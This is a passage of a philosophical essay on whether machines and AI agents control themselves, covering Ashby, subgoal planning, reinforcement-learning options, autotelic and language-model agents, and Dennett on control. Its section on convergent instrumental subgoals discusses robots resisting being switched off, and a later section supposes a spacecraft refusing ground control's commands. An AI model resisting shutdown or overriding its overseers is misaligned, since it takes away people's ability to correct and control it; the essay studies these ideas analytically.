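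The argument of 1962 is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a machine holds a number and seems to double it at each step, going from 3 to 6 to 12. Then it subtracts 7 and gets 5, after which it continues with 10, 20, 13 and 6. It looks as if the machine changed its rule when it reached 12. But a single rule covers the whole run:

- If the number is 10 or less, double it.
- If the number is more than 10, subtract 7.

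That rule never changed, and anyone who thought the machine only doubled numbers was wrong about the rule. Whenever a rule seems to change because of the machine's own state, a longer rule that includes the change stays the same. The 1947 paper is consistent with this, since it showed how an organization can *appear* to change when some variables jump in response to others.

If we now add a knob that sets the multiplier, someone can turn it from 2 to 3. This does change the machine's rule, but a person made the change. We could count her as part of the machine, and then the enlarged machine turns its own knob. But the enlarged machine has a longer rule, which covers her as well as the number, and that rule hasn't changed.

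A machine can therefore get a new rule only from something coupled to it. *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes Ashby as concluding that the "self" must be enlarged to include an outside agent. Ashby's homeostat, a machine meant to model how living things adapt, has this structure. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper explains that the homeostat's lower level works within a safe range of conditions. If the essential variables leave that range, an upper level resets the lower level's connections at random, and the homeostat survives if the new connections work. The same machine therefore counts as reorganising itself if we draw the system's boundary around both levels, but not if we draw it around the lower level alone, because the upper level is then an outside agent.

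Redrawing a system's boundary can just as easily make it count as controlling itself. A car can't do so alone, but it can if the system includes the driver. Likewise, a prisoner and his guard together form a system that confines itself. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster argued that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves. Anyone who claims that a system controls itself should therefore choose the boundary first, for reasons that don't depend on the claim.

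Ashby's argument doesn't refute self-control in the five-step sense. When the robot finds the plates stuck and fetches a tray, its subgoal changes, but its rule in Ashby's sense doesn't, because that rule already covers what to do when plates are stuck. Similarly, the ship can respond differently to the same wind without changing its rule. Ismael is talking about the link between stimulus and response, whereas Ashby's rule covers the whole state of the system, including its map. Ashby rules out a system that rewrites its entire rule without help, which people can't do either if they are deterministic. The notebook on Ashby expresses doubt that this is what most people mean by self-organization.

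The "second machine" does not have to be a separate object either. Berrisford describes two tennis players who stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again. He thinks that they act in a different, higher system while they are talking. He may be right, but they are still the same two people, and it would be odd to say that somebody else had changed their rules. A robot's processor can likewise carry out a plan at one moment and revise it at the next.

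### An AI agent and its copies

A robot's casing gives us a rough idea of where the robot stops, but many AI agents have no casing. Suppose a travel firm uses an agent to plan a customer's holiday. The agent has a language model, which is a program that produces text in response to text, as well as a prompt and tools for searching flights and writing files. The prompt contains the firm's instructions and a growing record of the job. The model writes a search command, a tool runs it, and the results go into the record, which the model reads before it writes the next command.

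The record has the same function as the ship's map, since it combines the goal, the search results and the agent's progress. The model, prompt and tools are coupled in Ismael's sense while the job lasts. If the model keeps nothing between steps except what is in the record, the model alone can't control itself, because it has nowhere to store a subgoal. The employee who wrote the instructions last month and hasn't looked since is in the clockmaker's position. A customer who answers the agent's questions during the job is coupled to it, but she is outside the system because she doesn't act on its commands.

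Babcock and McShea's account gives different results depending on where we draw the line.

| Boundary drawn around | Where the firm's instructions are | What follows for agency |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Outside, in the prompt | The guidance is largely external, so the model has less agency |
| The model and the prompt | Inside | More of the guidance is internal, so this system has more |
| The model, the prompt and the tools | Inside, together with the means of acting | The steering of the tools is internal too, so this system has more still |

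The agent does the same thing in every row. "The prompt controls the model" and "the agent controls itself" can both be true of the same work because they are about different systems.

The agent may also start further copies of the same model, say one for hotels and one for museums, each with its own record. Whether they form one system depends on what passes between them, not on their being copies. If the lead copy reads their reports and changes its instructions when the hotel copy finds that Rome is full, the group works like the ship and its crew. If it sends out instructions and never reads the replies, it is more like the clockmaker. Two copies might also rewrite each other's instructions, like the pair of hands in *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) that can draw each other although one hand can't draw itself. Neither copy would then be in charge of the other, so it would be more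 natural to look for self-control in the pair.

There may be no lead copy. Each copy could simply react in its own fixed way to notes on a shared page, and together they might still arrange a decent holiday, much as termites build a mound. But if the page holds a plan for the whole trip and the copies follow and update it, that plan is a map in Ismael's sense, even though no copy owns it. The customer could find out which arrangement she is dealing with by asking for Florence instead of Rome. She needs to ask only once if there is a lead copy or a shared plan, but otherwise she may have to tell every copy.

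Babcock and McShea note that an ant colony may be the agent for many behaviours, and each ant mainly a part of it. The same can be true of the copies. The hotel copy may control how it searches, while the group controls the order of the cities. When the lead copy tells the hotel copy to switch to Florence, the group is controlling itself, but the hotel copy is being controlled by another system.

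## How systems generate their own subgoals

Defenders of the origin view say that a subgoal is only the final goal worked out in more detail. Whether that is fair depends on how the system works it out. The heating controller only does arithmetic, but other systems search for their subgoals, learn them from experience or write them in English. In each case, somebody fixed part of the result beforehand and the system contributed the rest.

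### Planning backwards from the goal

Means-ends analysis is one of the oldest methods for generating subgoals. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used it in their General Problem Solver of 1959. Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver* explains that a user gives the program a problem with a goal, and the program works out the steps. It compares the present state with the goal and picks the action that would most reduce the difference. If it can't take that action yet, it makes the action's unmet preconditions into subgoals and treats each of them in the same way.

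Suppose the tea-making robot plans like this in a kitchen with an empty kettle and a table full of dirty plates:

1. The goal is tea on the table, and there is none. Pouring would fix that, but it requires hot water in the kettle and cups on the table. The robot has neither, so both become subgoals.
2. The robot starts with the cups. Setting them down requires a free patch of table. There isn't one, so a free patch becomes a subgoal.
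3. Carrying the plates to the sink would free a patch. This requires an empty gripper, which the robot has, so it carries the plates away and then sets out the cups.
4. Switching on the kettle would give hot water, but it requires water in the kettle. Filling the kettle becomes a subgoal. The robot fills it, boils it and pours.

The person who ordered tea didn't mention plates, but an engineer had already listed the robot's actions, with what each one requires and changes. According to the online guide *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, the General Problem Solver needed something similar, a table of which operations remove which differences. It could only handle well-defined problems such as logic proofs and word puzzles, according to the guide.

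The subgoal of clearing the table can almost be deduced from the order, the list of actions and the state of the kitchen. The engineer's wording also strongly influences the result. If she had written that cups need "a flat surface within reach" instead of "a free patch of table", a tray would have been enough, and the plates might have stayed where they were.

The planner has more to do when subgoals conflict. If the robot takes the cups out of the cupboard first, its gripper is too full to clear the plates off the table and make room for the cups. A good planner detects this and has the robot clear the table first, an order that neither the person nor the engineer worked out.

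People also make tea in stages. In *The Goal Circuit Model*, Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal divide the task into subgoals such as boiling the water and sweetening the tea, some of which also serve for making instant coffee. But they hold that practice gradually shifts control from explicit goals to routine, so someone who makes tea often may boil the water without setting that as a goal. Going through stages in order is therefore weak evidence that a system set any subgoals on this occasion, since a robot replaying a recording could do the same. Changing the kitchen and seeing whether the stages change too would help show whether the system had set subgoals.

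### Finding subgoals through experience

A planner needs a description of its actions, whereas an agent that uses reinforcement learning finds out by trial and error what its actions do. The environment gives it a number, the reward, and it learns to act so that the total reward is as high as possible. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, survey how such agents can learn in larger steps than single movements. The usual building block is an option, which is a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩:

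- *I* says in which states the option may start.
- *π* says how the agent acts while the option runs.
- *β* gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

An option for walking to the door might start anywhere in the hall, move the robot towards the door, and stop with probability 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else. Many options also have a reward of their own, such as 1 for reaching the door. This reward is internal to the agent and separate from the environment's reward.

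In some frameworks, such as MAXQ, the designer lists all the subtasks and how they fit together, and the agent only learns how to carry them out. Other algorithms look for subgoals in the agent's experience. Many look for bottlenecks, states the agent has to pass through to get from one region to another.

Picture two rooms of nine cells each, three by three, joined by a doorway one cell wide in the middle of the wall between them. The robot moves one cell at a time and never diagonally. There are 9 × 9 = 81 ways to pair a cell in one room with a cell in the other, and every route between such a pair goes through the doorway. One measure of how much routes depend on a cell *v* is its betweenness:

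*b*(*v*) = Σ *w*(*s*, *t*) × *σ*ᵥ(*s*, *t*) / *σ*(*s*, *t*)

Here *σ*(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, *σ*ᵥ(*s*, *t*) is the number of those that pass through *v* between *s* and *t*, and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the weight of that trip. If we count each pair once, and give trips between the rooms a weight of 1 and trips within a room a weight of 0, the doorway scores 81. The cell just inside either room scores 8 × 9 = 72, because routes that start at a cell don't count towards its score. All the other cells score much less. The algorithm therefore makes the doorway a subgoal and trains an option to reach it, without anyone having labelled it as a door.

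But the designer chose the weights before the robot entered the building, and that choice alone can change the subgoal. If trips within a room also have weight 1, the doorway still scores 81, but the cells on either side of it rise to 85. Each of them gets 80 from trips between the rest of its room and everything outside the room, and another 5 from trips within the room. The robot would then aim for the cell in front of the doorway instead of the doorway itself, though this would hardly change its route.

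External reward can also affect the subgoals. Şimşek and Barto, who proposed using betweenness in 2008, weighted each trip by the reward the agent can expect from it, as Klissarov and colleagues report. An earlier method looks for states that occur in successful attempts but not in failed ones, so it needs a definition of success. Even a robot that has found the doorway by itself goes there because there is reward in the far room. If the reward moves to the near room, the robot should learn to stop going through the door.

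A newer method needs no map. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) tested an agent on three image-based tasks, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent estimates a state's novelty at roughly 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times it has seen something similar, so the score falls from 0.5 after 4 sightings to 0.1 after 100. When a score is more than one standard deviation above the average, the agent works out which parts of the image made the state novel. Its subgoal is to reproduce those parts and ignore the rest. The agent did better than agents without options, and better than one whose subgoals covered the whole image. However, its designers fixed the novelty threshold, and the agent chose among its subgoals partly by how much outside reward they had brought.

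Another design choice is whether the agent can drop a subgoal. Some agents follow an option until its own stopping rule ends it, while others can interrupt it. An agent that can't interrupt its options will have trouble with the repaired version of step 3, which requires a system to be able to drop a subgoal that stops helping. People aren't very good at this either. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes experiments in which people set off for one of two equally distant targets and a disruption then moved them closer to the other. They typically kept going to their first target, although switching would have been quicker.

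### Agents that choose what to learn

The planner and the reward-seeking robot both work toward something they received from outside. Autotelic agents, from the Greek for "self" and "end", are supposed to provide their own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. For example, the description might be "the blue cup is on the shelf", and the function might return 1 when the cup is there and 0 otherwise.

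This is a stricter standard than setting subgoals. Colas and colleagues exclude agents that discover subgoals while pursuing a goal given from outside, and *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) excludes agents that follow instructions. Both exclusions apply to the tea-making robot, even though it set the goal of clearing the table. Some teachable agents are intermediate cases. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) describes ones that generate their own goals but let people influence how they do so.

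An autotelic agent needs some way to choose among its goals. It could prefer novel ones, or ones at which it succeeds about half the time. The trouble with preferring medium difficulty is that an agent trying to toss heads would find this moderately difficult forever and learn nothing. Many designers therefore use learning progress, which measures how much the agent's ability has changed:

LP(*g*) = |*C*ₙₒw(*g*) − *C*ₚₐₛₜ(*g*)|

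*C*(*g*) is the agent's estimated chance of achieving goal *g*. Suppose an agent has these four goals:

| Goal | Chance of success before | Chance now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Toss heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grow a plant | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Stack three boxes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An agent that chooses in proportion to learning progress will spend three quarters of its time on plants and one quarter on boxes. The boxes count because the formula ignores the sign of the change, so the agent returns to skills it is losing.

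In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used this formula with a small language model in a text-only world where the agent could pick things up and grow plants and animals. The agent had 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants lower down the food chain. In each of eight runs, it practised for 500,000 episodes. It learned to predict its own chances of success, including on goals it hadn't tried, and reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. The only other method that managed this learned faster, but it used groups of similar goals drawn up by experts.

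The agent decided what to practise and when, but Gaven and colleagues supplied all 25,000 goals and the test for success. Colas and colleagues found that most systems similarly rely on goal descriptions or success tests that somebody defined in advance. One exception they describe, IMAGINE, makes new goals by recombining the language of old ones. For example, an agent like this that has learned "fill the kettle" and "lift the cup" might try to fill the cup.

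The designers also supplied the rule for preferring one goal to another, and one could argue that this rule is the agent's real final goal. The agent takes up growing plants because it is getting better at it, and moves on when it stops improving. Growing plants would then be a subgoal, and learning would be the final goal. Colas and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that choosing goals by learning progress amounts, in a sense, to having the goal of learning.

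Gaven and colleagues' agent, however, gets its reward for growing the plant, not for improving at it. Learning progress affects which goal the agent picks, but the rule is more like a disposition to choose certain goals than a goal itself. Once the agent has chosen to grow a plant, that is its final goal. An agent that pursued progress as the formula measures it might fail on purpose now so that it could improve later, or let a skill lapse because the formula counts forgetting too, but this agent has no reason to do either.

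The whole system, including the part that picks the goals, is harder to describe this way. It tends towards general competence from many starting points. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all its goals with unfamiliar ones partway through training, it picked new ones to practise. These are the usual signs of goal-directedness, so it seems fair to say the system as a whole has a final goal of learning, even though the part that acts never represents it.

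Either way, the agent can't change the rule. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the term "proxy teleology" for systems whose standard of success comes from outside, including systems with explicit values that somebody else fixed. The term doesn't apply only if a system can revise its own purpose, a demanding standard that people may not meet either. Molinaro and Collins think evolution probably gave us the machinery that makes some things rewarding, but they doubt that it alone explains why anybody enjoys Sudoku.

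### Language models that write their own goals

A language model can write a new goal as a sentence, so it doesn't need a list of goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents without a task for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour a program reset each island and its agent's session, but the agents kept their notes. They built towers, spelled words with the cubes and bowled with the rock.

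One agent decided to climb the Spire, the highest point on the island, and failed. About an hour later it discovered that it could put a rock down and stand on it, and it reached the top that way. Eight of the thirteen agents eventually got there. This resembles the tea-making robot's planning, since getting higher was a precondition for reaching the Spire. But nobody had told the agents what the commands on their list, such as jump, place and throw, were good for. Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which even the designers hadn't known.

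Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents goals to test whether their notes helped. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible in an hour. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of thirteen newcomers. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, that agent's average fell from six towers to two. This is good evidence that the agent's own discovery led it to a subgoal that wasn't in its instructions, which was to get more cubes.

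The agents' final goals were less clearly their own. A file supplied with the agents described them as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents weren't just repeating their training, because they learned things about a world they had never seen before. That argument works for the mid-jump throw, but the idea of bowling surely came from people.

It is also hard to leave the choice of goals entirely to a language model. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents living together in a simulated world, the default prompt tells each agent that it has "no set goal" but then suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. An agent that goes exploring after reading this has chosen one of the suggested goals, although it could have ignored the suggestions. The study also has a version without any such instruction, which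 must be closer to a free choice, but the model's training still influences what it chooses.

Language-model agents can also break a task into steps and hand them to other agents as written subgoals. Feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993, is an older counterpart. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, "managers" set subgoals for "workers" and reward them for success, without seeing the details of the work.

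Suppose a customer asks the travel firm's agent for a week in Italy for £1,500. The lead copy divides the money into £400 for trains, £700 for hotels and £400 for everything else, and tells a helper to find seven nights in Florence for at most £700. Nobody gave the lead copy the £700 figure, just as nobody gave the heating controller its 50 °C. But the lead copy could have divided the money differently, and it can revise the split later. If the helper reports that the cheapest hotel costs £820, the lead copy can take the extra £120 from the £400 for everything else.

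The handover turns the lead copy's subgoal into a final goal for a helper that has seen only the instruction. The helper will therefore reject a £720 hotel that includes breakfast, even if the breakfasts would save the customer £100. If the lead copy had explained the reason for the £700 limit, the helper could have noticed that the limit no longer served its purpose. So how much an agent contributes to its subgoals depends partly on how much of the original goal it sees.

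### Subgoals that suit almost any final goal

Some subgoals are likely to appear whatever the final goal is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Their examples include acquiring resources, staying in operation and becoming more capable. People now call these convergent instrumental subgoals because systems with very different final goals converge on them as means. A robot that makes tea, one that sorts library books and one that guards a gate all need to charge their batteries. None can do its job while switched off, so each has a reason to avoid being switched off.

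In the two rooms, for example, a robot on the left has to go through the doorway to reach any of the nine cells on the right. An observer who sees it pass through can infer that its destination is on the right, but not which cell it is. Klissarov and colleagues note that bottlenecks depend mostly on the structure of an environment and not on where the reward is, so they remain useful when the task changes.

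The argument doesn't hold for every goal. A robot whose final goal is to switch itself off has no reason to keep running once it can switch off, and a second kettle won't help much with making one pot of tea. More cubes are useful for many purposes, but not for everything, even on an island full of building blocks. Deleting the rock trick there ruined the agent's tower-building but made no difference to its scores on three other goals, one of which was to build a single tower as tall as possible.

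Convergent subgoals are also poor evidence about who chose the final goal. Suppose we think a robot's owner and the robot itself are equally likely to have chosen its final goal, and we then see the robot charging its battery. If it would charge with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the probability that the owner chose the goal rises only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%. If it would charge with probability 0.9 in both cases, the probability that the owner chose the goal stays at 50%.

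A subgoal can look like a bid for independence even when someone else set the final goal. A robot that resists being switched off may seem to have plans of its own, but a robot told to make tea has the same reason to resist if it takes the order too literally, since it can't make tea once it's off. Its resistance would be worrying, and would show that the robot sets subgoals nobody asked for, but it wouldn't show that anyone other than the person who asked for tea had set the final goal.

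### How much the specification settles

The four mechanisms in the table below differ in how much the specification, meaning everything the designers and users fixed in advance, determines the next subgoal. The specification determines more when someone who has read it needs less additional information to predict that subgoal. It determines the most in the first row and the least in the last.

| Mechanism | What others fixed beforehand | What else she needs to know |
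|---|---|---|
| Means-ends planning | The final goal and the list of actions, with their preconditions and effects | The state of the kitchen |
| Bottleneck discovery | The reward and the rule for scoring states | The layout of the rooms, which the agent may have to explore first |
| Autotelic choice | The possible goals, the tests for success and the rule for choosing | The agent's own record of success and failure |
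| Language-model agents | The prompt, the tools and the training | The agent's notes, and probably what the model does when she runs it |

The order holds only for typical cases. A language model told to book the 9:15 train to Florence has very little left to decide, while a planner with thousands of actions could surprise its engineer. The autotelic agent with 25,000 ready-made goals is also more tightly specified in one respect than the agents on the island, which could write down any goal.

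The origin view describes a subgoal as the final goal worked out in more detail. This fits the top of the table best and fits less well further down, where the subgoal depends on things only the agent has found out. That makes the subgoal harder for others to predict, but being hard to predict isn't the same as being in control. A robot that chose its subgoals at random would be harder to predict than a planner, and it would rarely succeed in making the tea.

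## The objection that control lies with whoever set the final goal

Defenders of the origin view don't need the robot to be predictable. They can grant that it surprised everybody by fetching a tray, and still hold that it was only carrying out the order for tea. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system adopts its subgoals only because they serve its final goal.
2. Somebody or something else set that final goal.
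3. Whoever sets the goal that governs all of a system's other goals controls the system.

So control of the system lies outside it.

*Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) puts at the centre of practical reasoning the principle that means get their value from their ends. This gives Premise 1 some support. The robot has no use for an empty table once nobody wants tea. But Castelfranchi adds that an agent may need further ends to choose between means. A delivery driver might take the coast road instead of the motorway because she likes looking at the sea. Both roads serve her employer's goal, and she uses a goal of her own to choose between them. Premise 1 therefore fits the robot better than the driver, unless someone has also given the robot preferences.

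Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it is true of the robot. Whether it is also true of people, who didn't choose their first goals either, is discussed later.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, the only premise that mentions control. Someone who thinks the robot controls itself can accept that its goals form a chain and that the chain begins with somebody else. But premise 3 doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because two parties can control the same thing, as the captain and the person at the wheel both control a ship. The objector has to mean that whoever set the final goal has all the control, or all the control that matters.

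Wan, Braspenning and Vreeswijk state the origin view outright in *Limits to Ground Control in Autonomous Spacecraft*. They hold that an artificial agent's goals always depend on its designer's goals, even if the agent gets its goals at random, because the designer had reasons for building it that way. They conclude that only living organisms, whose goals evolved from scratch in a real environment, are truly autonomous. A machine can at best be "quasi-autonomous", meaning that it works as an autonomous agent would.

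The remark about random goals shows that a goal can depend on someone who doesn't control it. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that rolls a die every Sunday to choose among six hobbies. If it gardens this Sunday, that depends on her, because she gave it the die. But she doesn't control the choice, since she can't make it paint the fence instead without rebuilding it. Premise 3 therefore needs more support than the fact that designed goals depend on their designers.

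### Executive autonomy and goal autonomy

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) draws the most useful distinction for this dispute. Executive autonomy is the freedom to choose how to achieve a goal set by someone else. Goal autonomy, which Castelfranchi called motivational autonomy in 1995, means having goals of one's own and using them to decide whether to adopt new ones. The tea-making robot has executive autonomy because it can choose between the table, the tray and the windowsill, but it lacks goal autonomy if it can't refuse an order for tea.

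Castelfranchi also treats autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone, with regard to some goal, in some context. The robot is autonomous from the person with regard to the plates but not the tea, so the question of whether it is autonomous has no single answer.

Goal autonomy doesn't require an agent to invent all its goals. On Castelfranchi's account, X adopts Y's goal when X comes to have it because X believes Y has it, and X keeps it only as long as Y does. X may do this out of kindness, but more often X wants something in return. His example is Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who provide our dinner out of regard for their own interests. Suppose a customer sets the baker the goal of making a rye loaf by Friday. The baker adopts it because he wants the money, so making the loaf is a subgoal for him. The customer has set one of the baker's goals but not his final one, so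 premise 2 is false of the baker, at least in relation to the customer.

Castelfranchi distinguishes between ordering a system to do something and writing a goal into it. A system can disobey an order and needs some motive to obey it, but it has no real choice about a goal written into it. If a person tells a robot to make tea and nothing in the robot could ever lead it to refuse, the order has the same effect as typing the goal into its memory.

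In the European Space Agency design that Wan and colleagues criticise, a spacecraft carries a copy of a master schedule so that it can keep operating if it loses contact with Earth. The ground station writes the whole schedule, and the craft only expands abbreviated commands and fills in their settings. Wan and colleagues say this can't be called planning, and they point out that ground control can also bypass the craft's management system and command its instruments directly.

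One proposal is a spacecraft that compares every incoming goal with its high-level goals and rejects any that don't fit. For example, if ground control told it to point its antenna away from Earth for a month, the craft might refuse because it has a standing goal of staying in contact. Ground control would have to cooperate with the craft instead of commanding it. The craft would have goal autonomy with regard to ground control, even though engineers wrote the goals it checks commands against.

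Goal autonomy alone may not answer the objection, because the objector can move up a level and say that control lies with whoever wrote the high-level goals. Being able to refuse a goal also doesn't fully protect an agent from other people. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), which draws on a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, notes that one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that isn't in its interest. Castelfranchi thinks beliefs are better protected than goals, because nobody can be bribed or threatened into believing something. But a con artist can still change someone's beliefs with false evidence.

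### Motivations and top-level goals

Some computer scientists have tried to say what an agent must have at the top of its chain of goals to be autonomous. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) starts by defining an agent very broadly, as anything that serves a purpose. By this definition, a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. Observers ascribe a goal to the cup, which doesn't really have one, and they can differ. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea may think it is storing a customer's drink, or that it serves no purpose and can go back to the kitchen.

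If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain of goals would have no beginning. Luck and d'Inverno therefore hold that some agents must generate their own goals, and they call these agents autonomous. The goals come from motivations, which are desires or preferences such as greed. Greed doesn't specify a state of the world to bring about, but it can lead someone to form a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

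Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations. Achievement makes it fix tyres to cars, hunger makes it recharge when its power is low, and self-preservation makes it pause before it overheats. They call it autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

However, Luck and d'Inverno don't ask where the motivations came from, and a factory robot's obviously came from an engineer. The robot's motivations are also probably no different from goals. Luck and d'Inverno say that motivations, unlike goals, aren't describable states of affairs, but they define the robot's hunger as keeping up its power level, which is easy to describe. If the engineer made the robot recharge when its power falls below 20%, its hunger is a reference value, much like 20 °C on a thermostat. An objector can replace "final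 goal" with "motivation" in premise 2, and the argument works as before.

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argue that a system's autonomy does not depend on whether it had its goals from the start or acquired them later, or on whether they arose inside or outside it. Someone choosing between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously even if they already had both goals. The Unix operating system acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a program, and a machine could generate goals at random, but neither would be autonomous for that reason. Covrigaru and Lindsay add that no deterministic system has truly new goals, because every goal either comes from outside or arises as a subgoal.

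According to Covrigaru and Lindsay, a system's autonomy depends on which goals it can choose between. It needs several top-level goals, meaning goals that aren't subgoals of any others. Some of them should be homeostatic, meaning that the system has to maintain a state and never finishes. A boy asked to do the dishes has finished when the sink is empty, but a maid who has to keep the cupboard stocked with clean dishes never finishes. A chess computer can't decide to do anything except play chess. Choosing among subgoals isn't enough for autonomy, since every problem-solving program does that.

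So Covrigaru and Lindsay would deny autonomy to the tea-making robot because it has only one top-level goal, not because somebody else ordered the tea. If the robot also had to keep the floor clean, water the plants and stay charged, and could choose what to do next, it would come much closer to autonomy, even if its owner had given it all of these goals. This explains rather well why a third loop made no difference to the heating controller, which still had only one top-level goal.

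Their requirement may still be too easy to meet. Suppose a boiler heats both the radiators and a hot-water tank. The tank is 8 °C below its target and the radiators are 2 °C below theirs, so a valve sends the heat to the tank. The boiler is selecting between two independent homeostatic goals, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay can reply that autonomy is a matter of degree. They list ten marks of it, including varied behaviour and selective attention, and the boiler has few of them. They also concede something to the origin view by saying that if a system has knowledge but no built-in goals, any goals it pursues belong to the outside agent who set them.

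### New goals formed while pursuing old ones

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, take a position between these two. They accept that every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer or nature gave it. But an agent, in their sense, also develops new goals while it pursues the given ones. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try this on all sorts of objects. Some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish, so they might start looking for those fish before a hunt.

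Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil claim that such goals make an agent's actions more authentic, meaning that the actions reflect what the agent has experienced and learned as an individual. This implies that the goals are in one sense the agent's own, which is a weaker claim than that the agent controls itself.

The heating controller's target also varies, from 50 °C in one house to 45 °C in another, but only because the houses have different requirements. If two households swapped controllers, each controller would immediately set whatever temperature its new house required. By contrast, if two octopuses swapped reefs, the one that had learned to hunt with fish would look for fish, and the other wouldn't. The octopus's goal depends on its past as well as its present surroundings, which seems a good reason to call the goal its own.

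Premise 1 still applies to the octopus, because it looks for fish in order to catch prey. The monkey may be a better counterexample. According to Castelfranchi, one way to acquire a new final goal is for a means to become an end. If a well-fed monkey keeps cracking objects that have never contained food, cracking may have become a final goal for it. Premise 2 would then be false of that goal, because nature gave the monkey only an appetite. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't report testing this, and such a test wouldn't be conclusive, since nature may also have given monkeys a taste for play.

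In 2024, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that systems built on language models weren't yet agents. One of their examples was Coscientist, a chemistry assistant that planned and ran laboratory experiments but returned to its initial state after each one, so it couldn't build up a history. The island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied did keep notes, so by the standard of authenticity they had at least begun to have goals of their own, such as getting more cubes. But they adopted most of these goals to serve other goals, so an objector who accepts premise 3 would not be persuaded.

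### Causing and controlling

Dennett disputes premise 3, arguing that causing something is different from controlling it. He illustrates the difference by comparing remote control with a ballistic trajectory, in which nothing steers the object after launch. On his view, controlling an object requires information about how it is doing and a continuing power to act on that information.

A marksman chooses when to fire and where to aim, so he causes the bullet's path. But he controls only the gun, because he can't correct the bullet's path if a gust of wind catches it halfway, even if he sees it happen. The operator of a guided missile watches the target on a screen and sends corrections if the wind pushes the missile off course, so she controls it until it lands or the link fails. If the missile has its own sensor and steers itself, like the homing torpedo, then it makes the corrections, and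 she has no more control over it than the marksman has over the bullet.

A space probe starts out like the operator's missile and becomes more like the torpedo as it gets further away. Wan and colleagues explain that ground controllers see little of what happens on board a distant craft, because the link can't carry much data, and that long transmission times delay their response. Suppose a probe is 900 million kilometres from Earth. A radio signal travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so it takes 50 minutes to arrive. If the probe starts to tumble, ground control finds out 50 minutes later, and its first correction takes another 50 minutes to get there. If a fault would destroy the probe in less than 100 minutes, only the probe itself can correct it in time.

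Ground control can still decide which moon the probe will photograph next month, because a 100-minute delay is short for that purpose. Whether someone controls a thing therefore depends on how quickly the relevant disturbances develop compared with how quickly she can respond.

The same reasoning applies to the past. A person's upbringing may be the reason she wants to be a doctor, but past events can't respond if she now considers becoming a plumber. A mother who telephones every week and threatens to stop paying the fees has some control over her daughter's career, because she is getting information and acting on it. Once the mother stops calling and paying, she is only one of the causes of that career. So the past doesn't control a person even if it determines everything she does, which is why Dennett can hold that self-control is independent of determinism. Elsewhere, in *Nijmegen Lectures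 October 2018*, he defines autonomy as self-control and finds a basic form of it in bacteria, oak trees and ants, none of which chose their goals.

I think the reply defeats premise 3 as it stands. Setting a system's final goal gives a person control only if she can also find out what the system is doing and intervene. Someone who orders tea can do both if she stays in the kitchen, but neither if she then catches a flight.

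The robot is still making the tea for the absent person, as the objector might point out, so the origin argument succeeds in showing that the robot serves somebody else's purpose. But a thing can serve a person's purpose while that person isn't controlling it. A bullet serves the marksman's purpose after it leaves the gun, and a coffee cup serves its owner's purpose when she is out of the room. The robot can likewise serve somebody else's purpose and be in control of how it does so.

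### A designer who foresees everything

Dennett's reply depends on feedback, so the objector should look for a case in which nobody needs it. Suppose a designer foresees every situation her kitchen robot will meet. The table may be clear or full, the kettle full or empty, and the cups clean or dirty, which makes eight situations. She builds in the response she wants for each, then leaves and never checks on the robot.

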